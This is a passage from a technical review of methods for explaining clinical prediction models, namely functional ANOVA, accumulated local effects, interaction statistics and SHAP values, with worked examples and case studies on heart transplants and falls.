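Each one-way effect is therefore $0.44(x^2-1)$. This is lower than the conditional curve because both conditional curves include what the two measurements share, so it is counted twice.

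The variance of each curve is $2a^2 = 0.389$, and their covariance is $2 \times 0.36 \times a^2 = 0.140$. The variance of their sum is 0.389 + 0.389 + 2 × 0.140 = 1.06, which is 78% of the model's total variance of 1.36. The two-way effect accounts for the other 22%. This pure product model is therefore mostly one-way under the generalised decomposition, but entirely two-way under marginal averaging.

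### Shares with covariance terms

In the generalised decomposition, the variance of the predictions is

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \sum_u \mathrm{Var}(f_u) + 2\sum \mathrm{Cov}(f_u, f_v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are sets of predictors. The second sum covers pairs of effects in which neither set contains the other, since all other covariances are zero. In the product example, each curve has 29% of the variance, the two-way effect has 22%, and the covariance between the curves accounts for the remaining 21%.

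Dividing that 21% equally gives each curve 39%. In general, this method adds each effect's covariances with all the others to its own variance, so the shares always total 100%, but some can be negative. Suppose a model's log-odds are $2x_1 - x_2$, with the same correlation of 0.6. Its variance is 4 + 1 − 2.4 = 2.6. With covariances included, $x_1$ has a share of 108% and $x_2$ has −8%, although the model uses both. With covariances excluded, $x_1$ has 154% and $x_2$ has 38%. Anyone publishing an importance table for correlated predictors should therefore state which kind of share it contains.

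Because there can be so many effects to estimate, *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) assumes that most of them are absent.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu proposed another way to avoid impossible patients in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016). Their accumulated local effects measure how the prediction responds to small changes in a predictor, using only patients who are already near that value, and then add up the responses:

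$$f_i(x) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x} E\left[\frac{\partial F(X)}{\partial X_i} \,\Big|\, X_i = z\right] dz - \text{constant}$$

To estimate the curve for creatinine clearance, an analyst divides the range of clearance into intervals. The analyst then runs the model twice for each patient, once with clearance set to the lower end of the patient's interval and once with it set to the upper end, leaving everything else unchanged. The average difference between the two predictions in each interval is the change in the curve across that interval, and adding up these changes from the lowest interval to the highest gives the curve. This takes two predictions per patient, or about 65,000 for the transplant training data, compared with about 650,000 for marginal averaging at 20 values.

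The intervals should be narrow enough that the altered records stay realistic, but wide enough to contain a reasonable number of patients. The method also requires values that can be ordered, which a predictor such as primary diagnosis does not have.

In the product example, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $0.6z$ among patients whose first measurement is $z$. Accumulated local effects add up these average slopes to give $0.3x_1^2$, or $0.3(x_1^2-1)$ after centring, which is half the height of the conditional curve. In Liu and colleagues' 2018 analysis, the other half is a "cross effect", which arises because the second measurement also changes between patients with low and high values of the first. For the model $x_1 + x_2$, accumulated local effects give a slope of 1 for $x_1$, which is its true coefficient, while conditional averaging gives 1.6.

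The table compares the four methods on the product example. Percentages are of the model's variance and are rounded.

| Method | One-way effect of $x_1$ | Each one-way effect | Two-way effect | Covariances | What the one-way curve describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | How the average prediction changes if everyone gets this value and keeps their other values |
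| Conditional averaging | $0.6(x_1^2-1)$ | 53% | 32% | −38% | The average prediction for patients who have this value |
| Generalised decomposition | $0.44(x_1^2-1)$ | 29% | 22% | +21% | This predictor's part in the sum of curves that best reproduces the predictions for real patients |
| Accumulated local effects | $0.3(x_1^2-1)$ | 13% | 30% | +43% | The total of the model's responses to small changes, each measured in patients near that value |

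Hooker's generalised decomposition leaves the least variance in the two-way effect because its curves fit the model best. It is therefore the better version for measuring how much of a model a set of curves can represent. Accumulated local effects are easier to calculate. Apley and Zhu note that Hooker's method must solve for all the effects at once and requires an estimate of the predictors' joint distribution, which is hard to obtain when there are many predictors. They also suggest that making effects uncorrelated may matter less for plotting than ensuring that decomposing an extracted effect again returns only that effect, as it does with accumulated local effects.

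*Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (Iwasawa and Matsumori, 2024) makes this property one of several requirements for separating one-way effects from interactions. For example, every effect must also average to zero, and a group of predictors must have no joint effect if the model can be written without one. Accumulated local effects meet all the requirements, but partial dependence does not. In the product example, subtracting the average prediction left the marginal curve at −0.6 for every patient, so it fails the requirement to average to zero.

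### Closed forms for the generalised effects

Hooker's conditions identify the effects but do not provide a formula for them. Ferrere and colleagues published explicit solutions in 2026, one for categorical predictors and one for continuous ones. Both solutions build the effects from functions divided by the probability of the values involved.

For two continuous predictors, the building blocks in Ferrere and colleagues' *Generalized Functional ANOVA* are $\phi_m(x_1)\phi_n(x_2)/p_{12}(x_1,x_2)$. Here $p_{12}$ is the joint density, which is high where patients are common, and each $\phi$ is a polynomial whose integral over the predictor's range is zero. Averaging over patients multiplies by the same density, which cancels the division. For any function $g$ of the first predictor,

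$$E\left[\frac{\phi_m(X_1)\phi_n(X_2)}{p_{12}(X_1,X_2)}\,g(X_1)\right] = \int \phi_m(x_1)g(x_1)\,dx_1 \int \phi_n(x_2)\,dx_2 = 0$$

Every building block for a pair therefore meets Hooker's condition, however strongly the two predictors are correlated. The only remaining task is to find how much of each block the model contains, which least squares can do.

The theorem assumes that every predictor has a limited range and that the joint density stays above some positive minimum throughout the box formed by those ranges. The normal distributions in the product example do not satisfy this, because their density approaches zero. Clinical data will often violate it too, since some combinations of values never occur.

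Ferrere and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial model with known effects and found that it recovered them. The correlations between the three predictors were only about 0.17, so this was not a hard test. They also tried normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, restricted to a limited range, which violates the density assumption. They report that the method still worked.

On the six public datasets described earlier, they checked Hooker's condition. For interactions that accounted for at least 1% of the model's variance, the correlation between a two-way effect and either of its one-way effects was always below 0.10. The calculation took less than 12 seconds for each model. They do not yet have a theory of how fast the estimates improve with more data. Rare combinations of measurements are especially difficult because dividing by a tiny density produces enormous values.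 The software therefore sets a floor on the estimated density, usually 0.01, but 0.1 for the boosted-tree model on the Pima diabetes data.

For categorical predictors, Ferrere and colleagues use differences between categories in place of polynomials. This version works for any pattern of correlation, even when some combinations of categories never occur, but the decomposition is unique only if every combination occurs. If no patient has both of two conditions, for example, there are only three kinds of patient, and a constant and two one-way effects can match any predictions for them. An interaction would be redundant, and we could not tell from the data whether the model contains one.

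When several decompositions are possible, the algorithm chooses one by working through the building blocks in a fixed order, starting with one-way effects, and keeping a block only if the earlier ones cannot reproduce it. In one test, the model's formula used three predictors, and the third was an exact copy of the second. The decomposition assigned their combined effect to the second predictor, because it came earlier in the order, and nothing to the third, even though the formula included it. Swapping these two columns would have reversed the result.

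The one-way effects captured much more of the predictions for some datasets than for others. For a model that classified mushrooms from 22 characteristics, they reproduced the predictions almost perfectly, and the calculation took 0.3 seconds. They reproduced 45% of the variance for the board game Connect-4, 36% for the video game Dota 2 and only 0.3% for poker hands. The poker result makes sense because the value of a hand depends on how its cards combine. None of these datasets contains patients, so the results do not show how well one-way effects would describe a clinical model.

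### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should be "true to the model", which favours marginal averaging, or "true to the data", which favours conditional averaging. The disagreement is mainly about what an explanation should show when two predictors are correlated and the model uses only one of them.

Suppose the log-odds equal $x_2$. Marginal averaging gives $x_1$ no effect, since changing $x_1$ never changes a prediction. Conditional averaging gives it an effect of $0.6x_1$, because patients with high values of $x_1$ tend to have high values of $x_2$. Supporters of marginal averaging consider this an error, and it could be a serious one in an audit. For example, the transplant neural network does not use race as a predictor. If Black and White recipients differed in kidney function, conditional averaging would still give race an effect,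 and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

Supporters of conditional averaging can argue that this effect is informative because it shows that the model gives different average risks to different groups, which matters to patients whether or not the model uses race as a predictor. They can also object that marginal curves depend on predictions for patients who could not exist. Suppose two tests always agree. A model that uses only the first test and a model that uses only the second then make identical predictions for every patient. Conditional averaging gives both models the same explanation, but marginal averaging does not.

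But a model in use can receive combinations of values that no patient has. If someone enters a creatinine of 900 instead of 90, the recorded urea stays the same, and the model still produces a risk estimate. Whoever is responsible for the software needs to know how it behaves in such cases, and conditional averaging cannot show this.

As Herbinger and colleagues note in the context of Shapley values, conditional averaging also requires estimates of how the other predictors are distributed at each value of the one under study. These estimates are hard to obtain when few patients have that value. The curves may also provide little information about the particular model. If its predicted risks are correct on average at every value of creatinine, the conditional curve on the risk scale is the death rate among patients with each creatinine value, which one could plot without a model.

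The generalised decomposition avoids some objections to both. It gives $x_1$ no effect when the model's output is just $x_2$, and it needs no predictions for impossible patients. But it becomes unstable when two predictors are nearly duplicates. If their correlation is 0.99, replacing the curve $x_2$ with an identical curve for $x_1$ changes the predictions by only 2% of their variance. The estimates for the continuous datasets left up to 15% of the variance unexplained, so errors of this size could shift an effect from one measurement to the other.

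A hospital that wants to know which inputs a model responds to should use marginal averages and check separately for extrapolation. If it wants to describe the predictions that different groups of patients receive, it should use conditional averages. In either case, the curves should be labeled with the kind of averaging used.

### The averaging in the heart-transplant study

The notation in the heart-transplant supplement could mislead a reader about this. Pigot and colleagues write the one-way effect as a conditional average,

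$$\phi_i(x_i) = E[f(\mathbf{X}) \mid X_i = x_i] - E[f(\mathbf{X})]$$

but the procedure they describe sets predictor $i$ to $x_i$ in every record and averages the predictions. That is marginal averaging, as they call it themselves later in the supplement, so the first term should be $E[f(x_i, \mathbf{X}_{-i})]$. With independent predictors the two would be equal. In the product example, the formula as written gives a U-shaped curve and the procedure gives a flat line.

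They also describe the procedure as preserving the correlation structure between predictors, which is only partly true. When the analyst overwrites creatinine clearance, each patient's 21 other values stay together, so the correlations among those predictors survive, but their correlations with clearance are lost. For a two-way effect, the procedure takes both values from the same real patient, so the pair occurs in the data, but it then combines that pair with the remaining 20 values of every other patient.

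Pigot and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that this can evaluate the model at rare or absent combinations, and could in principle distort which effects the lasso selects. Anchoring at a reference patient would not solve the problem, because that patient may not exist either. They mention Hooker's approach of giving more weight to regions with many patients, but did not use it or measure how much extrapolation affected their results.

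One of the two reasons they give for thinking that the effect was limited is that the nomograms kept their discrimination on later patients, whose characteristics had changed considerably. This is some evidence that the selected terms were useful for prediction, but it does not validate the shapes of the curves. In the product example, marginal averaging with a two-way term predicts perfectly, yet a reader would still conclude that neither measurement matters on its own.

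The other reason is that the lasso selected the same terms for the nomograms when they repeated the procedure with three random seeds. This does not test extrapolation. The decomposition contains no randomness, and they kept the source models and the data fixed, so any distortion would have been the same each time. They concede that the analysis does not address extrapolation directly.

The controls, logistic regression and IMPACT, could not reveal the problem either, because marginal averaging recovers an additive model's curves no matter how strongly the predictors are correlated. Only a model with interactions, such as the neural network or the tree ensembles, could show a distortion.

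Plotting accumulated local effects beside the marginal curves for those models would be a direct check. Liu and colleagues' 2018 paper recommends this kind of comparison when predictors are correlated. If the curves agreed, extrapolation probably did not distort the shapes much. A disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the curves in the product example differ even though the model follows the same formula everywhere. Counting the altered records that lie far from every real patient would help show whether extrapolation was the cause.

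## What does a two-way importance show about two factors acting together?

The size of a two-way importance share does not reliably show whether two factors make each other worse or act separately, even when the predictors are independent. The share depends on how common the factors are and on whether the analyst decomposes log-odds or risks. It can be tiny even when the interaction more than doubles the risk of the few patients it affects.

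### The same model in different patients

In the A-and-B score, −3 + A + B + 2AB, having both signs adds 2 to the log-odds on top of what each sign adds alone. The two-way share was 11.1% when half the patients had each sign. If each sign instead occurs independently in a proportion $p$ of patients, the share is

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1+2p)^2 + 2p(1-p)}$$

| Patients with each sign | Patients with both | Difference in the one-way effect of A, present minus absent | Two-way share |
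|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.02 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.2 | 11.1% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 2 | 11.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 2.8 | 2.2% |

The score is the same in every row. At 90%, most patients have both signs, but the two-way share is only 2.2%. Almost everyone has B, so A adds 3 to the log-odds of almost everyone who has A, and a one-way effect can represent that. At 1%, the share is small because hardly anyone has both signs.

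A pair's share in an intensive care unit may therefore be several times its share in an outpatient clinic. For two yes-or-no signs, the interaction contrast transfers better between settings. It is the log-odds with both signs, minus the log-odds with each sign alone, plus the log-odds with neither. Here it is 1 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 2, however common the signs are. Two continuous measurements have no single contrast, because its value depends on which measurement values the analyst compares.

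### Log-odds or risk

Two signs can also interact on one scale and not on another. Suppose each sign is again present in half the patients and the score is log-odds = −3 + 2A + 2B. The score has no product term, so its two-way effect is exactly zero on the log-odds scale. The signs do interact on the risk scale. The risk is 4.7% with neither sign, 26.9% with one and 73.1% with both, so A raises the risk by 22 percentage points in a patient without B and by 46 points in a patient with B.

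Decomposing the risks instead of the log-odds gives one-way effects of ±17.1 points for each sign and a two-way effect of ±6.0 points. The two-way share is now 5.8%, although the model and the patients are the same.

Epidemiologists call a departure from adding up risk differences *additive interaction*, and a departure from multiplying ratios *multiplicative interaction*. The ratios can be of risks or of odds, and this score gives a different answer for each:

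- A multiplies the odds by 7.4 whether or not B is present, so there is no interaction between the odds ratios.
- A multiplies the risk by 5.7 without B but only by 2.7 with B, so the interaction between the risk ratios is negative.
- The risk differences show a positive interaction, since A adds more points when B is present.

Decomposing log-odds measures multiplicative interaction, which means that the odds ratio for two factors together differs from the product of their separate odds ratios. *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?* (Wright, Ziegler and König, 2016) uses the same definition for genes. Under this definition, two genetic variants that each have an odds ratio of 1.5 do not interact if the odds ratio for having both is 1.5², or 2.25.

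The choice of scale can also make models appear to disagree when they don't. If an analyst decomposes a random forest on its usual scale, risk, and boosted trees on theirs, log-odds, the forest may appear to have more interactions even if both models give every patient the same risk. The logistic regression in the heart-transplant study had no interactions on the log-odds scale but would have had some on the risk scale.

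Log-odds are the natural scale for checking how a model adds up its inputs, but risks are usually more useful for deciding which patients to watch most closely. A risk difference of 46 percentage points means more additional events per hundred patients than a difference of 22.

### Statistical and biological interaction

Neither kind of statistical interaction establishes biological interaction, in which two factors take part in the same disease mechanism. Suppose 10% of patients die of other causes, factor A kills a fifth of those who would otherwise have survived, and factor B independently does the same. The risks are 10% with neither factor, 28% with one and 42.4% with both. Adding the risk differences would predict 46% for patients with both factors, and multiplying the odds ratios would predict 58%. The true figure is lower than either prediction, so the interaction is negative on both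 scales. The two factors nevertheless act through separate mechanisms, and their effects overlap only because some patients would have died from either factor alone.

An absence of interaction is also inconclusive. Suppose 5% of patients would die only if they had both factors, and another 5% would die if they had at least one. On the risk-difference scale, the first group creates a positive interaction and the second creates a negative one of the same size. These cancel out, even though 5% of patients have a disease process that needs both factors.

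The interaction between kidney function and clinical status in the heart-transplant network could therefore reflect physiology, the choice of scale, or how surgeons select patients.

### Interactions that cancel out

Opposite effects in different patients can cancel in a one-way curve, as they did in the marginal curves for the product of two measurements. For example, suppose signs A and B are each coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the model's log-odds are the product AB. The presence of A then raises the log-odds by 2 in patients with B and lowers them by 2 in patients without B. If each sign is present in half the patients, both one-way curves are flat and the two-way effect accounts for all the variance. An importance table with only one-way effects would give A and B zero importance, even though they are the model's only inputs.

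Whether the effects cancel exactly depends on the proportion of patients with each factor. If 70% have B and half still have A, the curve for A rises and A alone accounts for 16% of the variance in the model's predictions, while the curve for B stays flat.

A product of three signs, ABC, is harder to notice. All three curves are flat and all three heat maps are blank, because for any values of two signs, the third is equally likely to make the product positive or negative. All the variance is in the higher-order remainder, so an explanation made of one-way and two-way effects would have a fidelity of zero, which is a good reason to publish fidelity beside the plots. The problem would also show in the total importance index, which would be 100% for each sign.

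Partial cancellation is more likely in practice. In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) simulated an outcome equal to $x_1^2\,x_2\,(1+x_3)$ plus noise, with independent predictors and an average of −1 for $x_3$. The factor $(1+x_3)$ therefore averages zero, which makes the true one-way curve for $x_1$ flat. The curves for $x_1$ were nearly flat in all the models they fitted. Yet one can calculate from the distributions they used that effects involving $x_1$ account for two-thirds of the variance of the noise-free function, with about 21% coming from its two-way effect with $x_3$ and 46% from the three-way effect.

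### Individual curves

The simplest check for cancellation is to plot the individual conditional expectation curves before averaging them. Each curve shows how the prediction for one patient changes as one predictor varies and the patient's other values stay fixed. Marginal averaging already calculates these curves, so plotting them needs no extra predictions.

If a predictor has no interactions, its individual curves are parallel. For the A-and-B score, the lines for A are steeper in patients with B. For the product AB, half the lines go up and half go down. The same happens for ABC, so individual curves show a three-way interaction that does not appear in any one-way or two-way plot.

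Patients have different baseline risks, which can make hundreds of curves hard to compare. Subtracting each curve's average removes those differences and leaves the shapes. The curves still do not show which other predictor makes their shapes differ. Like marginal averages, they can also involve extrapolation when predictors are correlated.

### The H-statistic

To find the partner, one can calculate an interaction score for each pair. Friedman and Popescu proposed the most widely used one, the H-statistic, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). Write $P_j$ and $P_k$ for the centred partial-dependence curves of two predictors and $P_{jk}$ for their centred joint surface. Then

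$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum \left(P_{jk} - P_j - P_k\right)^2}{\sum P_{jk}^2}$$

where both sums run over patients. With independent predictors, this is the variance of the two-way effect divided by the combined variance of that effect and the pair's two one-way effects. For the A-and-B score it is again 11.1%, because the score has no other predictors. For AB alone it is 100%.

In a larger model, H² and the importance share can rank pairs in opposite orders, because H² leaves every other predictor out of the denominator. Suppose the total variance of the log-odds is 1. One pair has one-way variances of 0.3 and 0.3 and a two-way variance of 0.1. Another has one-way variances of 0.01 and 0.01 and a two-way variance of 0.02. Their importance shares are 10% and 2%, but their H² values are 14% and 50%. H² ranks the second pair higher, even though its interaction is much weaker, because its one-way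 effects are so small.

In simulations by Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), reported in *REPID*, one variable's interaction with $x_2$ was twice as strong as another's, but the H-statistic was close to 1 for both pairs when the one-way effects were small. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a worse failure. In a boosted model fitted to simulated data, the H-statistic missed the true interaction and was highest for two pairs of variables that had no effect on the outcome, probably because the formula divides one nearly zero number by another when variables are irrelevant.

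Friedman and Popescu advise looking for interactions only among predictors that matter to the model overall, which should prevent many such errors. They also suggest using a reference distribution to judge whether an interaction statistic is high. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) explains that the analyst creates artificial datasets that contain no interactions, refits the model to each and recalculates the statistic. A pair of clinical predictors would then need a value well above those that appear by chance. Because this requires many refits, it is practical only for someone who can retrain the model.

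### Regional effects

A regional effect is a one-way curve for a defined group of patients. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio's method, REPID, finds the groups with a decision tree. It calculates each patient's curve for one predictor, centres the curves, and tries splitting the patients at different values of every other predictor. It keeps the split that makes the curves within each group most alike, then repeats this inside the groups. REPID measures how strongly another predictor interacts with the first by how much splitting on it reduces the spread of the curves.

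In one REPID simulation, the slope of the outcome with respect to $x_2$ was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on the values of $x_1$ and $x_3$. The average slope was 4, which matched none of the four groups. REPID split the data on $x_3$ first and then on $x_1$, and the four resulting curves removed 97.5% of the spread that the single average curve had hidden.

Clinicians would probably find a curve for creatinine clearance in ventilated patients easier to use than a heat map. A type of model called CALM is built from such curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that CALMs were never less accurate than additive models without interactions on 24 datasets, and used only about eight extra curves. In a user study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from CALM plots than from heat maps. A curve can apply under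 more than one condition, so it can also represent a three-way interaction, which an EBM limited to pairs cannot.

Regional methods can also miss interactions. For the product ABC, splitting on either B or C alone leaves half the curves for A rising and half falling in each group. Neither split helps by itself, so a tree that chooses one split at a time might stop, although splitting on both would separate the rising curves from the falling ones perfectly. Individual curves are therefore worth plotting even when a regional method detects no interaction.

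Regions are also only a rough approximation when an effect changes gradually. If the slope for one measurement rises steadily with another, any cut-off is arbitrary. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) models the gradual change instead. It divides a predictor's range into intervals, measures how each patient's prediction changes across the interval, and fits smooth curves relating those changes to the other predictors. The curves' shapes show whether an interaction is linear, a product of two one-predictor functions, or something more complicated. In simulations, the method worked well for pairs of predictors but had trouble with strong correlations and higher-order interactions.

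### Small shares that matter to a few patients

A variance share depends on both the size of an effect and how many patients have it, so a large effect in few patients gets a small share. Suppose the two signs in the A-and-B score occur independently, each in 2% of 50,000 patients, and other predictors bring the standard deviation of the log-odds to 0.6. The two-way effect accounts for 0.4% of the variance, so most analysts would drop it. About 20 patients have both signs. If their other predictors are average, the full model gives them a risk of 73%, compared with about 28% without the two-way effect.

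Before dropping a pair, it is therefore worth checking how large its effect gets and how many patients have an effect near that size. For a pair of rare but serious conditions, these checks are more informative than the pair's share of the variance.

But a large effect estimated from 20 patients may also be wrong. The uncertainty in an estimated interaction depends mostly on the smallest of the four groups, which here is the group with both signs. With 20 patients in that group, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.5 on the log-odds scale. An interaction of 2 could be distinguished from zero, but one of 0.5 could not. Even with four groups of equal size and similar risks, estimating an interaction as precisely as a one-way difference takes about four times as many patients.

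Testing many pairs also increases the number of false positives. With 22 predictors and no true interactions, testing all 231 pairs at the usual 5% level would produce about 12 false positives on average. With 100 predictors, there are 4,950 pairs and about 248 false positives. A stricter threshold removes most of these but also misses many weak interactions that are real.

Wright and colleagues tested how well random forests find interactions among 100 genetic variants in 1,000 simulated people. Two variants interacted, five had only one-way effects, and the other 93 had no effect. The forests often used the interacting variants, but three measures of pairwise importance rarely identified the pair. With moderate effects, all three measures ranked the pair highly more often when its variants had only separate one-way effects than when they had only an interaction. The measures detected the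 pair very poorly when other variants had strong one-way effects, and they ranked common variants higher than rare ones.

None of these measures was a functional ANOVA share. Functional ANOVA subtracts the one-way effects first, so those effects should be less likely to appear as an interaction. But it cannot recover an interaction that the forest never learned. Wright and colleagues point out that forests can fail to learn an interaction when neither variable has an effect of its own, because splitting on either variable first does not improve the prediction.

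### The falls study

In a large study of falls, adding selected interactions and nonlinear terms improved prediction only slightly. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (2026) used the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland, 3.85% of whom had a fall or related injury within a year. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues started with a Cox model, which adds up the predictors' contributions to the logarithm of the hazard, the rate at which events occur. They then trained a random survival forest and used its SHAP values to decide which predictors to drop, which needed a nonlinear term and which pairs to include as interactions.

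From the 1,711 possible pairs of 59 candidate predictors, they kept four interactions, which paired age with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and loop diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). The model also gained nonlinear terms for age, frailty, body-mass index and area deprivation, and lost 15 predictors. The C-index, the counterpart of AUROC for the timing of events, is the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients has the event first. It rose from 0.715 to 0.719, with a 95% confidence interval for the improvement of 0.001 to 0.007. The improvement was therefore probably real but small, and some of it may have come from the nonlinear terms. The calibration slope hardly changed.

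When the team started from all 409 available predictors, they selected only two interactions. The C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722 and the calibration slope from 0.846 to 0.952, but this time the procedure also dropped 304 predictors. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a simpler model that overfitted less.

The team's May 2026 preprint, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, had selected 221 interactions instead of four. It used a somewhat different group of 245,614 patients and followed them until their first fall rather than for one year, so the two results are not directly comparable. Adding only the 221 interactions raised the C-index from 0.805 to 0.811.

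The procedure in the preprint would tend to select too many pairs. It divided patients into groups by one of ten variables, such as age above or below 65, and tested whether the SHAP values of other predictors differed between the groups. With thousands of patients, this test detects trivial differences. The SHAP values can also differ without any interaction. If stroke always raises the predicted risk by the same amount but is more common in older patients, more older patients will have a high SHAP value for stroke.

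The preprint reported that existing literature supported all its recommendations. If reviewers can find support for all 221 interactions, clinical plausibility is a weak test of whether any one of them is real. Testing the model on new patients is a stronger check, although the C-index, like AUROC, hardly changes when an interaction affects only a few patients. To check the interaction between age and stroke, one would compare predicted and observed falls separately in younger and older stroke patients.

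### Sums or products?

Liu and Hiabu object to additive decompositions more generally, arguing that opposite effects can cancel in SHAP values, that one-way curves can hide interactions, and that averaging over correlated predictors leads to extrapolation. Their simulated example also shows that an additive decomposition can spread a simple product over many terms. Functional ANOVA splits the rule $x_1^2\,x_2\,(1+x_3)$ into a one-way effect of $x_3$ with 10% of the variance, two-way effects with 21% and 23%, and a three-way effect with 46%. A reader who saw only the one-way and two-way plots would see effects covering about half the variance and would have little chance of guessing the rule. A product of ten predictors could split into up to 1,023 effects.

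Their alternative, Tensor Separation Learning, builds a model from a few products, each multiplying one positive curve per predictor, so a reader can plot every factor separately. They compared it with other readable models on 27 datasets with numerical outcomes. An older method based on products was the most accurate on 13, while Tensor Separation Learning and EBMs led on five each. On data about social mobility, Tensor Separation Learning's typical error was about half that of the EBM and the tree ensembles.

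That strong result for products applies only partly to clinical risk models, because medicine already works mostly with additive scores on a logarithmic scale. If each of three conditions doubles a patient's odds of death, the functional ANOVA of the log-odds has three one-way effects and no interactions. Liu and Hiabu attribute the social-mobility result to data known to be additive after taking logarithms.

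Yan and colleagues describe transparent models such as Cox regression as the standard for clinical risk prediction, and these models can perform about as well as more complex ones. In *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026), a study of 3.5 million Swedes, a neural network with 2,500 predictors had an AUROC of 0.88 for fractures within two years, and Cox models with 35 and 400 predictors reached similar values.

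The objection still applies to products that remain after taking logarithms, as when one condition switches off or reverses the effect of another. Even then, Liu and Hiabu acknowledge that different sets of factors in a product model can give almost the same predictions, so repeated training runs may produce different curves. They also concede that EBMs remain the stronger readable models when a problem is largely additive. For most clinical scores, a sum on the log-odds scale therefore seems the better starting point. A model with products is worth trying when one-way and two-way effects leave much of the variance unexplained.

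## Would another method, model or sample give the same explanation?

Clinical papers usually explain black-box models with SHAP values, which by definition divide each interaction equally among the predictors involved.

### From effects to SHAP values

SHAP values come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players who join a team one at a time. Here the players are predictors. The payout for a set $S$ of predictors is how far the average prediction moves when those predictors take the patient's values:

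$$v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_{-S})] - E[F(X)]$$

A predictor's SHAP value is the average amount it adds to the payout when it joins, over every possible order of joining.

In the A-and-B score, −3 + A + B + 2AB, half the patients have each sign. For a patient with both signs, fixing A first raises the average log-odds from −1.5 to −0.5, so A adds 1. Fixing A after B raises the log-odds from −0.5 to 1, so A adds 1.5. The average of the two is 1.25, and by symmetry B also gets 1.25.

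The functional ANOVA effects give the same answer without going through the orders. By construction, $v(S)$ is the sum of all effects whose predictors are all in $S$. A two-way effect therefore enters the payout when the second of its predictors joins, and a three-way effect when the third one does. Each predictor in a group is equally likely to join last, so on average it receives an equal part of the group's effect:

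$$\phi_j = f_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k f_{jk} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k<l} f_{jkl} + \dots$$

If a patient's two predictors have one-way effects of 1 each and a two-way effect of 0.5, SHAP splits the two-way effect equally, giving each predictor a value of 1.25. This equal split also holds for correlated predictors, provided that the effects and the SHAP values use the same averaging. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) study the link between functional ANOVA and SHAP.

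Gevaert and Saeys, in *PDD-SHAP*, use the formula to compute SHAP values faster. They train a sum of low-order effects to imitate the black box, then calculate the SHAP values from those effects. On census data, one version took about 6 seconds to train and 0.02 seconds to explain 1,000 people, while three existing methods took between 67 and 1,061 seconds. The resulting values leave out any higher-order effects that the imitation lacks, so their accuracy depends on how closely the imitation matches the black box.

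### What happens to the interaction

The patient's two SHAP values of 1.25 do not show that the signs interact. A score with no interaction would give this patient the same prediction and the same SHAP values if it started at −1.5, added 1.25 for each sign present and subtracted 1.25 for each sign absent.

Values from many patients reveal more:

| | SHAP value of A, A absent | SHAP value of A, A present | Difference in SHAP value | True change in log-odds when A is added |
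|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B absent** | −0.75 | +0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **B present** | −1.25 | +1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |

Among patients with A, the SHAP values average 1, which is the one-way effect. Whenever predictors are independent, the average SHAP value at each value of a predictor gives its one-way curve, and the scatter around that curve comes from interactions. The scatter understates the size of these interactions, however. Adding A changes the log-odds by 2 more in patients with B than in those without, but this difference is only 1 in the SHAP values because SHAP assigns half of the interaction to B.

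SHAP values have an advantage over one-way effects when an interaction's effects cancel out in the one-way averages. If the model is the product of two signs, A and B, each coded +1 or −1, both one-way curves are flat. The SHAP values are +0.5 or −0.5 for every patient, so a SHAP ranking at least shows that the model uses both signs.

### Why methods disagree

Importance rankings can differ for the same reason. For the A-and-B score, sign A accounts for 44% of the variance if an analyst ignores the interaction, 50% if the analyst assigns half of it to A, and 56% if the analyst assigns all of it to A. These differences are small, but for the product AB the three shares are 0%, 50% and 100%.

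*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreements between explanations of the same kind to two choices: how much of each interaction to count, and how to average over correlated predictors. Its example is the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, in which $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each +1 or −1 and $x_4$ tends to be higher when $x_3$ is +1. The one-way effect of $x_1$ is zero, while a method that counts interactions in full gives $x_1$ an effect of $3x_1x_2$. Marginal averaging gives $x_4$ an effect of $2x_4$, and conditional averaging adds a part that comes from the $x_3$ term.

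The proposed remedy for disagreement between methods is to explain the model separately in groups of patients. Among patients with $x_2 = 1$, no interaction remains, and every method gives $x_1$ an effect of $3x_1$. Splitting on $x_3$ as well removes the disagreement about $x_4$. Disagreement between methods therefore means that the model contains interactions or that its predictors are correlated, and splitting the patients can show which.

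SHAP values also depend on the reference group, because they divide the gap between a patient's prediction and that group's average prediction among the features. In the A-and-B score, each of the two signs gets 1.25 when the reference group is all patients, but 2 when it is patients with neither sign, because the gap grows from 2.5 to 4. Similarly, SHAP values for a model trained on hospital inpatients could be much larger if the reference group is healthy outpatients rather than inpatients.

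Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method makes assumptions and that papers should report them. They cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The comparison included methods other than SHAP and its variants, so it doesn't show how much two SHAP analyses would differ.

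### Equally accurate models with different effects

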